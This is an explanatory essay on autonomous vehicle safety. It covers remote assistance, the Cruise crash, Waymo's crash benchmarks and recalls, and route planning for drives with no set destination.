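*Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) covers a video of a traffic break in which a Waymo car drove as if its software had registered no uncertainty. This is the most dangerous kind of failure, because when the software is wrong but registers no uncertainty, nothing prompts the car to slow down, ask for help or stop.

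### The cost of false alarms

Developers can make a novelty detector more sensitive, but it will then also react to more harmless scenes. Suppose a car meets one novel event per 10,000 miles, and its detector catches 95 per cent of them but gives one false alarm per 500 miles. Over 10,000 miles, the car has 20 false alarms and an average of 0.95 true ones. So a detector that misses few novel events still gives about 21 false alarms for each one it catches.

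According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its cars drove more than four million miles a week in February 2026. At these invented rates, such a fleet would have about 8,000 false alarms a week, detect 380 novel events and miss 20. If every alarm stopped a car in its lane for two minutes, the fleet would block lanes for about 280 hours a week. If the car asked a person a 30-second question instead, answering would take about 70 hours of staff time a week, less than 1 per cent of the time available with 70 people on duty around the clock. So false alarms may be tolerable if the car can keep moving while it waits for an answer.

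A less sensitive detector might give one false alarm per 5,000 miles but catch only 70 per cent of novel events. The fleet would then get only about three false alarms for each true detection, but it would miss 120 novel events a week instead of 20.

It's also hard to know whether a detector catches 95 per cent, because it may do much worse on events nobody thought of than on those in its tests.

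### Slowing down

If a car cannot reliably identify what is ahead, it can drive slowly enough to stop within the distance its sensors cover clearly. Suppose that distance is 30 metres and the car takes half a second to respond. If it can brake at 7 metres per second squared, it can drive at up to 62 km/h. On a slippery road where it can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the limit is 36 km/h.

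However, slowing down doesn't resolve the uncertainty. The Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for the flooded road and then drove into the water. On a freeway, a slow car may also endanger the traffic behind it.

Lower speed gives the car more time to ask for help. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car at 62 km/h travels about 170 metres while it waits, and a car at 15 km/h travels about 40 metres. Remote assistance therefore suits a car that has stopped in front of a confusing road closure much better than one that is about to hit something.

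### Asking a person

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere looks at what the car's sensors show and answers a question or suggests what to do. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They worked from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo said they advise the car but do not drive it. Only a team in the United States that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car.

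Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that its staff cannot drive a truck remotely. If a truck sends a query about an unusual road closure, for example, a specialist can offer information or advice, but the truck acts on that input only if it finds a safe way to do so. May Mobility, a driverless shuttle company, similarly answered that its agents can suggest or approve a choice outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but the software has to validate the choice and can reject, change or delay it.

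This check may not stop bad advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) reported that every company it questioned claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. The incident was apparently the one described in Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), in which a remote agent told a car to continue past a school bus with its lights flashing. A person who has just dismissed 21 false alarms may also be less careful with the next alarm.

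### The Cruise crash

If the car can't continue, or asks for help and gets no answer, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which means a stable, stopped state. Koopman notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the risk in this state isn't necessarily minimal. For example, a car parked on a railway crossing is stable and stopped, but a train could hit it.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the street ahead against the pedestrian signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane when the Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The investigation that Cruise published includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The main events, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit her, were:

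| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to send braking and steering commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

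The software detected the collision but got its location wrong. It inferred the location from the objects it had been tracking just before, when the lidar sensors used for this could detect only the woman's raised leg, and classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane. Although it was already in that lane, the lane's edge was mislabelled on the map, so the car drove on to find an acceptable place to stop. One of its side cameras showed her legs throughout.

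Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car was following a procedure for a different kind of collision. It stopped when it did because the woman's body resisted its movement and affected the wheels, which put the car into a degraded state. Koopman writes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided the initial collision with her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman concludes from the same analysis that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. She was then about 6.6 metres ahead, and the car needed about 4.8 metres to stop when braking at 7 metres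 per second squared, which left about 0.2 seconds to respond. Hardly any human could react that fast, but computers can, and the industry often cites fast reactions as an advantage of automated cars.

There is much less doubt about the second movement. Exponent itself writes that an attentive human driver would have checked what had happened before driving on. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait for remote staff and stay still until it has established where everyone is, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move so soon after a collision because earlier ones had been criticized for blocking traffic.

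### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software already treated a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car would sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars held up traffic.

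The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also covers the police, fire and emergency management departments. It cites Waymo's figures that 829 cars were operating in the affected area and that they stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times in total. The car eventually drove on in 96 per cent of these cases, and someone had to retrieve it in the other 64 or so.

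As an invented example of how such a backlog can grow, suppose 20 remote agents serve 800 cars and each request takes a minute, so the agents can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every two hours. The agents get about seven requests a minute and easily keep up. During a power cut, each car asks after every ten minutes of driving. At 20 answers a minute, each car gets an answer only once every 40 minutes. It spends ten of those minutes driving, one with an agent and the other 29 waiting, so about 580 of the 800 cars are waiting at any moment.

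With twice as many agents, about 360 cars would still be waiting. If the cars instead requested help half as often, about 380 would be waiting. Doing both would nearly clear the queue. Waymo said after the outage that its confirmation checks dated from its early deployment, and that it was giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. The change should reduce the number of requests, but it removes a check in cases where the car is wrong.

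Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Some stalled cars were blocking other robotaxis. According to a post by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

An earthquake could be worse for automated cars than the San Francisco power cut. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and a car without a connection can't ask anyone for help. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

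### Stopping in the way of emergency crews

During the outage, a stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another was in the way at the substation fire, and firefighters had to spend time moving it. A third blocked a fire crew heading to a different fire, and a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first warned driverless car companies to avoid the area. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times that day, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

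Waymo told regulators in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the cars' effects from the outage's, but thinks the records omit many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down. At a city hearing in March, Waymo representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

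Such cases also happen without a power cut. In an earlier filing, SFMTA counted more than 50 incidents by August 2023 in which driverless cars impeded emergency crews, including by driving over fire hoses. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo froze across a street and forced an ambulance heading for a mass shooting to back out and take another route, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. In July 2026, federal regulators identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded that the makers fix the problem (Moon 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

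Emergency workers can switch off a Waymo car's driving system and move the car themselves. San Francisco's emergency management director complained that this was turning them into the cars' "default roadside assistance". Waymo replied that emergency workers had asked for the feature and that it tries to limit its use.

Stopping usually protects the passengers, but it can shift the risk to someone else, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. If that patient dies, crash statistics will not include the death. No single stopping rule works in every case. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but the Waymo cars in San Francisco needed to get out of the way. A car that has misread the scene may choose the wrong response.

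### Whether such a car is fully automated

Senator Markey's office wrote in the *Remote Back Seat Operators (RAOs)* report (2026) that using remote workers raises questions about the "true level of autonomy" companies have achieved. Critics can say that a car drives itself only when driving is easy if it needs a person to tell it what to do in confusing situations.

Aurora replies that the automated driving system still performs the whole driving task. It compares its specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers, since a driver who phones a dispatcher about a closed road is still driving. The definition of Level 4 supports this, because it requires a car to reach a minimal risk condition without human help but doesn't forbid advice. The deciding factor is then what the vehicle does if nobody answers. Aurora says its trucks would still be safe and could, for example, pull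 off the freeway. Waymo's cars also stopped by themselves during the power cut, so they arguably met the definition even while blocking streets.

The reply is less convincing when a human agent supplies the judgement. SAE counts tactical decisions, such as whether to pass a stopped bus, as part of driving. If a car would pass only with the agent's approval, the agent has made part of that decision, even though the software steers. The software can reject the agent's advice, but that helps only if it can recognise bad advice, which it may be unable to do if it requested help because it couldn't interpret the scene.

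How much this matters depends on how often the cars request help. Aurora told Senator Markey only that the frequency varies, and May Mobility declined to give a rate because companies measure it differently. A car could be Level 4 whether it requests help once a month or at every set of roadworks.

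## What driverless fleets have met on public roads

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat and had far fewer injury crashes than the company would expect human drivers to have over the same distance. Yet between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued five recalls because of how its cars drove around school buses, floods, roadworks and police officers. Most of the failures behind the recalls didn't cause a crash, so few of them appear in the crash figures.

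### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes crash figures for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It gives the difference from human drivers both as a percentage and as a number of crashes, and dividing the number by the percentage gives the counts behind them:

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
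| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

These figures include crashes that other people caused. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, which accounts for almost half of the total reduction. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to Geo.tv's *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes (88, compared with an expected 169). Many of these were probably human drivers running into the back of a Waymo, which its software can do little to prevent.

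Waymo's reported crash reductions have stayed large as its mileage has grown. In a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer at intersections. Waymo later reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes overall at 170 million miles, and again at 220 million (Waymo, 2026).

Each total includes all the earlier miles, so a recent decline in safety could be hard to notice. But the figure stayed at 82 per cent between 220 and 271 million miles, so the reduction over the latest 51 million must have been roughly 80 to 85 per cent, assuming the benchmark stayed about the same. These figures show no sign that the cars crashed more often as the fleet expanded.

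### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records from the counties where the company operates and state estimates of how far people drive there. They include only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, and leave out freeways. Because crash rates are higher in dense areas, they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. This method compares Waymo's cars with average driving in the same areas, which is a coarser comparison than the one Quartz (2026) described, with human drivers on identical routes.

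The researchers count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A Waymo car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if the researchers compared it with one crash in 200 miles.

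Human drivers also fail to report many crashes to the police, whereas companies must report even minor contact to NHTSA. By a federal estimate, about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would still be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for the other two outcomes in this way.

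The choice of benchmark also explains most of the variation between cities in Waymo's percentage reductions. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmarks differed much more, at 6.71 and 2.49, so the reductions were 90 and 65 per cent. An error in one city's benchmark could change that city's percentage a lot without any change in how the cars drive.

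The comparison with human drivers still can't be adjusted for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is unfair to robotaxis if they do an unusually large share of their driving then. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The comparison therefore tests whether replacing average driving with Waymo's reduces crashes, which is an easier standard to meet than the "careful and competent" driver in British law. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers. If such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, they would have had about 512 injury crashes over this distance, and Waymo's 183 would still be 64 per cent fewer.

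Waymo employees did much of this research, but outsiders can check a good deal of it. The company publishes its mileage and the federal report number of every crash it counts, and several of the papers behind the method have passed peer review. On Waymo's page, David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, praises this openness but doesn't endorse the percentages. Quartz reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on mapped urban roads and catastrophic crashes are rare.

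Three serious crashes are enough to show a large improvement. If the benchmark of 58 is right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is about 85 to 99 per cent. The count could still rise, because Waymo does not count a crash in this category until it has the police report.

The injury figures make it plausible that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, but the number of deaths can't yet confirm it. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would die over 271 million miles. At most, all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, and a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a two in three chance of three deaths or fewer. Even with no deaths, Waymo's mileage would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, so it is a poor match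 for city taxis.

### Other fleets

None of this evidence transfers to other companies, whose cars have different sensors and software. American rules require Tesla and Zoox to report crashes as Waymo does, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of driverless miles, and judging that rate requires a benchmark for the same streets. The 10 million miles Tesla has announced may include miles with a human supervisor. Even if they were all driverless, they would be enough to show an improvement as large as Waymo's in injury crashes but not in serious ones, because human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rates would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance and only two serious ones.

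The American reporting order doesn't cover Baidu and the other Chinese fleets. To compare them with Waymo, researchers would need driverless mileage, a benchmark from local police records, and crash counts that use the same definition of a crash, none of which a company provides by stating that it has had few accidents.

### Five recalls in a year

A recall in the United States is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect. When the defect is in software, the company can usually send the fix wirelessly. Because Waymo owns its cars, it has sometimes installed the fix before filing the notice.

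| Recall | Cars | What the cars did | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped, then drove on too early | New software |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop | Limits on where and when they drive |
| Freeway work zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove in at speed | New software, closure data |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered and kept going | No freeway trips |
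| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of the officer | New software |

After the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted its cars the same day, as NHTSA's filing shows. The other cases took longer.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had a rule for this, and the cars did slow down or stop. But it also had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a December 2025 notice on NHTSA's website, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus and made it drive on to clear the road.

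Both rules existed before the fault, which appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software began to treat the waiting car as an obstruction. In terms of the rulebooks that Censi and colleagues proposed, the designers had ranked two rules wrongly, and nobody noticed until the new predictions brought them into conflict.

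Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and by 17 November every car had new software that prioritizes staying stopped over getting out of the way. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

But the violations continued. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* quotes a December letter in which the Austin school district counted at least 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. In January 2026, Waymo cars again illegally passed a stopped bus, and the National Transportation Safety Board later opened an investigation. A remote agent had apparently told a car to go on, so no change in the ranking would have prevented the mistake.

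In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations in question happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. The update may have removed the fault it was designed for but left others that cause the same violation, and an observer at the roadside couldn't tell which fault was responsible.

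### Freeway work zones

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on a single day. The closures were planned, so Waymo could have put them on the cars' maps in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. For example, software that treats a stalled car in its lane as more important to avoid than a row of cones will steer through the cones. A Bay Area couple told CBS News that their Waymo had sped through a construction zone with police behind it (*Waymo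 recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

Waymo again stopped its freeway trips and rewrote the software to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow down if the car might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ways to help. Slowing down when unsure is a general precaution, so it could help with layouts nobody tested. The company began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

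Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more cars did so on 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes these figures from the recall documents, in which Waymo reports no collisions or injuries. The California DMV cited three entries into construction zones in Burlingame and the police traffic break on Interstate 280, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

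The traffic break had no cones or closure signs, only patrol cars moving slowly across the lanes. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes the Waymo edging towards an opening and then hesitating, so the software may have assigned low confidence to the manoeuvre. The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, and its officers had to work out for themselves how to stop a car that had no driver to signal to.

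On 11 November, the DMV barred the cars from California's freeways, calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped its freeway trips in other states a week later. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a remedy and that freeway trips remained suspended.

None of these failures affects the crash percentages much. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and a car that drives through a work zone or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to a crash count. If the car had a one in a thousand chance of hitting a child each time it illegally passed a bus, the chance of a collision across Austin's 19 violations would have been about 2 per cent, so the absence of a collision is weak evidence that the violations were harmless. Humans pass stopped school buses too, and Waymo considered their rates before deciding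 on the recall. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per stopped bus for both human drivers and Waymo's cars.

### The officer who disappeared from view

On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this sequence, based on Waymo's recall filing:

1. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped.
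2. Cross-traffic briefly hid the officer from the car.
3. The intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward.
4. Another vehicle came out from behind a large obstruction, and the two collided.

The car evidently had a rule about obeying police officers, since it recognised the signal and stopped. But it seems to have lacked any memory of the order, because it behaved as if the order had ended once it could no longer detect the officer.

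Programmers could make the car remember an officer's order to stop, but the memory is useful only if the car can tell when the order has ended. If the car waits ten seconds after losing sight of the officer, it might move too soon, because a bus stuck in the intersection could hide the officer for fifteen. If it waits until it detects the officer's signal to go, it may wait indefinitely after the officer has left and the traffic lights are working again, becoming another stalled car in an emergency crew's way.

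People usually judge whether an officer's order still applies from its purpose. An officer stops one stream of traffic so that another can cross. In this case, the cross-traffic that hid the officer was probably the reason for the order, so its presence suggested that the order still applied. A driver who understood this would keep waiting without having learned any rule about hidden officers. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, adds that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules, so a car can't rely on the traffic light when it is unsure what the officer wants.

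Preventing the crash might not have required memory or understanding, though. The other vehicle emerged from behind a large obstruction, where a driver following RSS would have taken extra care. Even a car that had lost track of the order might have avoided the collision by creeping forward slowly enough to stop, depending on the other vehicle's speed.

In August 2026, Waymo wrote that when an officer uses hand signals at a crash site, its software "must understand the intent of those signals", and that models trained on both images and language help with this. In mid-September, the company started sending out an update for the hand-signal fault, and it finished on 6 November, six months after the crash.

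Testers could find out how much the update changed by varying the scene. They could hide a simulated officer for two seconds, twenty seconds or two minutes, replace the officer with a second one halfway through, or with a road worker holding a sign, or have the officer walk away as the lights come back on. If the car passes only the tests that resemble the May crash, its engineers have probably added a timer. If it also waits and moves off correctly in the other cases, it doesn't matter much for safety whether we call that understanding.

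### Why foreseeable situations still caused failures

Like the San Antonio flood recall, the others involved situations that Waymo's engineers had at least partly prepared for, so they don't directly support the argument that nobody can list every circumstance. The cars failed because the software ranked two rules wrongly, didn't recognise a closure, slowed when it should have stopped, or dropped an order too soon.

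A team can plan for a familiar situation and still miss some of its variants. Each added rule can also conflict with the existing ones. The roughly 200 rules in Censi and colleagues' estimate make about 19,900 pairs. Most pairs never conflict, but someone has to find those that do. For example, "don't block a bus" and "stay stopped for a bus" seem compatible until a car has to apply both to the same bus.

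The school-bus fault also shows that a software update can break something that worked before. The cars had the same two rules before August 2025 without this problem, and a change to another part of the software caused it. Engineers therefore have to repeat old tests after every update, including tests of behaviour they didn't intend to change.

There is a reason not to read too much into how ordinary these situations are. Regulators look for patterns, and a pattern needs several similar events. Twelve citations for passing school buses attract attention, while twelve failures in twelve bizarre situations look like twelve separate accidents of fate. So recalls would mostly concern familiar situations even if novel ones caused just as many failures. (One of Waymo's earlier recalls, over a towed vehicle whose movement the software could predict wrongly, was at least a little odd.)

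### Whether the fixes generalise

Waymo's defenders can describe the recalls as evidence that its system learns from the road. The company's monitoring detected the first known school-bus case without a citation, and the whole fleet had new software eight weeks later. Waymo also uses an AI program called the Critic to check millions of road miles a week for undesirable driving, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. While the company made these repairs, its injury-crash rate stayed far below that of human drivers.

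Critics can answer that the company keeps fixing only its latest failure. In April the problem was ramp closure signs, in May it was cones, and by November it was closed lanes again and a line of patrol cars. If the software had learned to recognize closed roads in general, fixing one of these problems should have helped with the others. The continued school-bus violations also fit this view, as does Koopman's argument that in a heavy tail each repair removes very little of the risk.

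The public record on work zones and school buses fits the critics' interpretation better. Waymo reported a fix for each, but the same kind of violation recurred within months. This is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because nobody outside the company can tell how many closures and buses the cars handled correctly.

The number of incidents alone doesn't show whether Waymo's June update worked, because it also depends on how many freeway closures the cars encountered. Suppose they encountered 1,000 closures in April and May and entered 13 of them, a failure rate of 1.3 per cent. If they then encountered 10,000 in October and early November and entered 11, the rate fell to 0.11 per cent, and the update worked well but not well enough. If they encountered only 900, the rate was 1.2 per cent and the update did almost nothing. With more cars on the road, the number of incidents can rise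 even while the software improves.

The most useful figure would be the number of failures per encounter before and after each fix. Waymo could count encounters by matching its cars' routes with school bus timetables and road authorities' closure records, so that the count included closures the software never recognised. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate had fallen from 1.3 per cent to below 0.13 per cent, it would need about 2,300 encounters in a row without a failure. Simulated closures could supply some of these before the cars return to the freeway.

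The rate of failures per encounter would still not show whether a fix works beyond the case that prompted it. To test that, engineers could leave some variants out of the repair, much as researchers can leave a kind of scene out of training. For example, they might adjust the software using road closures with cones, then test it on closures with only patrol cars or a single worker with a flag. If failures fall only at closures with cones, that fix is as narrow as the critics say, and a regulator would have good reason to ask for more before lifting a ban.

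Such tests would have to use the exact software the company plans to release. The engineers shouldn't choose the variants themselves, because they would probably pick ones they had already thought about. A state highway department could supply better ones from its own closures, since its workers know which layouts confuse human drivers.

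## Driving with no destination, and driving for pleasure

The failures behind Waymo's recalls could have happened on any trip, whatever the passenger's reason for taking it. But some people think a trip taken just for the drive is harder to automate, because they can't see what goal a program would be given if nobody tells it where to go.

Mokhtarian and Salomon (2001) argued in *How Derived is the Demand for Travel* that people sometimes travel for its own sake, although transport planners usually treat travel as something people put up with to reach an activity somewhere else. They called this undirected travel, in which travel is "not a byproduct of the activity but itself constitutes the activity". Their examples include joyriding, hiking, amusement park rides and motor racing. An undirected trip can still have an endpoint. A race has a finish line, for example, but nobody would travel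 there if there were no race.

Mokhtarian and Salomon treat driving for pleasure as a matter of degree, with a recreational drive near one end and a medical appointment at the other. Someone may drive to a café 40 minutes away mostly for the drive, and may even have decided to go out before thinking of the café. If they enter the café's address in an automated car, the car will probably take the fastest road and spoil the trip. A destination entered in the app therefore doesn't show whether the passenger cares about arriving.

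### How common it is

In May 1998, Mokhtarian and Salomon's team mailed a questionnaire to 8,000 residents of three neighbourhoods in the San Francisco Bay Area, and about 1,900 sent back usable answers. The questionnaire asked how often they did 13 kinds of travel beyond what they needed. About three-quarters sometimes or often travelled just for the fun of it, and more than half sometimes or often chose a more distant destination than necessary, partly for the fun of getting there. Travelling with no destination in mind came ninth of the 13, and driving an off-road vehicle for fun came twelfth.

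However, the questionnaire counted any movement as travel, including a walk around the block, so these answers don't show how many people go for aimless drives. Mokhtarian, Salomon and Redmond (2001), in *Understanding the Demand for Travel*, also warn that the sample may not represent the general population. People who enjoy travel may well have been more willing to complete the 14-page questionnaire.

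National surveys suggest that most undirected travel is walking. *Who travels for travel's sake* (Hook, Jin and colleagues, 2025) classed 9.6 per cent of the trips in a 2023 Dutch survey as undirected, and these were overwhelmingly on foot. They lasted 36 minutes on average, compared with 19 for other trips, but covered less distance. In England, 9 per cent of trips had the purpose "just walk" (*NTS 2025*, a factsheet on the National Travel Survey). That came to 79 walks per person in the year (*NTS 2025 trips by purpose age mode and sex*).

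*Exploratory investigation of motivation, time use, and intent* (Papon and Meissonnier, 2013) found that outings without a precise destination made up less than 3 per cent of trips in France's 2007–08 national survey. The American trip categories in the Federal Highway Administration's *Vehicles and Travel Demand* (2025) don't include undirected travel, so pleasure drives are presumably among the 24 per cent of household trips labelled "other social/recreational".

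None of these figures counts aimless drives separately, and the English survey excludes travel off the public highway, such as driving on dirt tracks (*Chapter 6 Glossary and definitions*). Hook, De Vos and colleagues (2022) describe their study, *‘On a road to nowhere….’ analyzing motivations for undirected travel*, as the first to analyse these motivations empirically. Their data come from Flanders during the spring 2020 lockdown, when people had few places to go. Aimless drives are probably a small share of car trips, but they are common enough that a car meant to replace a human driver everywhere should be able to make them.

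### Planning a route without an endpoint

An ordinary route planner needs an endpoint because it looks for the quickest or cheapest path between two places. But programmers can give it a different objective. Suppose a passenger wants a scenic drive of up to two hours that ends back at home, and that someone has rated the scenery on every road from 0 to 3. The planner could then look for the route with the highest score:

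score = sum over all roads on the route of (minutes on the road × scenery rating)

The total time must be no more than 120 minutes, and the route must finish where it started. The planner might compare these four routes:

| Route | Minutes | Score | Score if repeats earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill roads, rated 2 | 110 | 220 | 220 |
| Lake shore, rated 3, with an hour of motorway rated 0 | 115 | 165 | 165 |
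| One pretty lane, rated 3, driven round 12 times | 120 | 360 | 30 |
| The whole coast road, rated 3 | 130 | over the time limit | over the time limit |

With the first version of the score, the car would drive round the same lane 12 times. Badly designed rewards produce absurd results like this, and the programmer can prevent this one by giving no points for roads the car has already used. Montaigne followed a similar rule when he travelled across Europe in 1580 and 1581. Mokhtarian and colleagues quote his secretary, who wrote that Montaigne said he could not go off his path because his only plan was to travel in unknown places. He was carrying out that plan as long as he didn't take the same route or see the same place twice.

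The passenger doesn't need a planned loop either. At each junction, the car could choose at random among the roads that still leave enough time to get home. On a two-hour drive, it would rule out any road that would take it more than 30 minutes from home after the first 90 minutes. It could use the same method to make sure it has enough charge to reach a charger.

Finding the best possible loop on a large map is what mathematicians call an orienteering problem, and no known method solves every large case quickly. But an approximate answer is good enough here, because a slightly less scenic route does no harm.

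It's harder to know what the passenger would enjoy. "Somewhere nice" could mean cliffs, old villages or an empty road, and the scenery ratings might reflect other people's taste. This is a semantic gap, but it affects only the choice of route. If the planner chooses badly, the passenger has a dull drive and can ask for another route, whereas a similar gap in the rule for following distance could cause a crash.

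### The most probable path

If the driver enters no destination, Tesla's driver assistance "chooses the most probable driving path or suggests a destination based on your driving", according to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the Model S owner's manual. Tesla doesn't explain there how the software determines which path is most probable. It seems to mean the way drivers usually go, or the way this driver usually goes.

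Always taking the most likely road would be a sensible default for someone driving to work who hasn't entered the address, but it is nearly the opposite of what a wandering driver wants. At a junction where 70 per cent of drivers go straight on into town, 25 per cent take the ring road and 5 per cent turn off into the hills, a car with this default will never go into the hills. A car that chose at random in those proportions at 20 such junctions would have a 64 per cent chance of taking a hill road at least once.

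Tesla drivers can change the route with the turn signal. According to the Model S manual, signalling on a city street tells the car to turn. A later version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, for the Model 3, describes the signal only as a way to indicate a preference. It also warns that signalling may not cancel a turn or lane change already in progress, so a driver who changes their mind has to take over.

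Nobody can take over in a driverless taxi, so the software has to handle late requests. Suppose a passenger sees a sign for a waterfall and asks the car to turn while it is travelling at 50 km/h. If the car takes a second to process the request, then brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared to take the turn at 20 km/h, it needs about 54 metres. If the turning is only 30 metres away, the car should drive past and come back. Treating the request as a preference is safer than treating it as a command, provided the software checks that the turn is possible before starting the manoeuvre.

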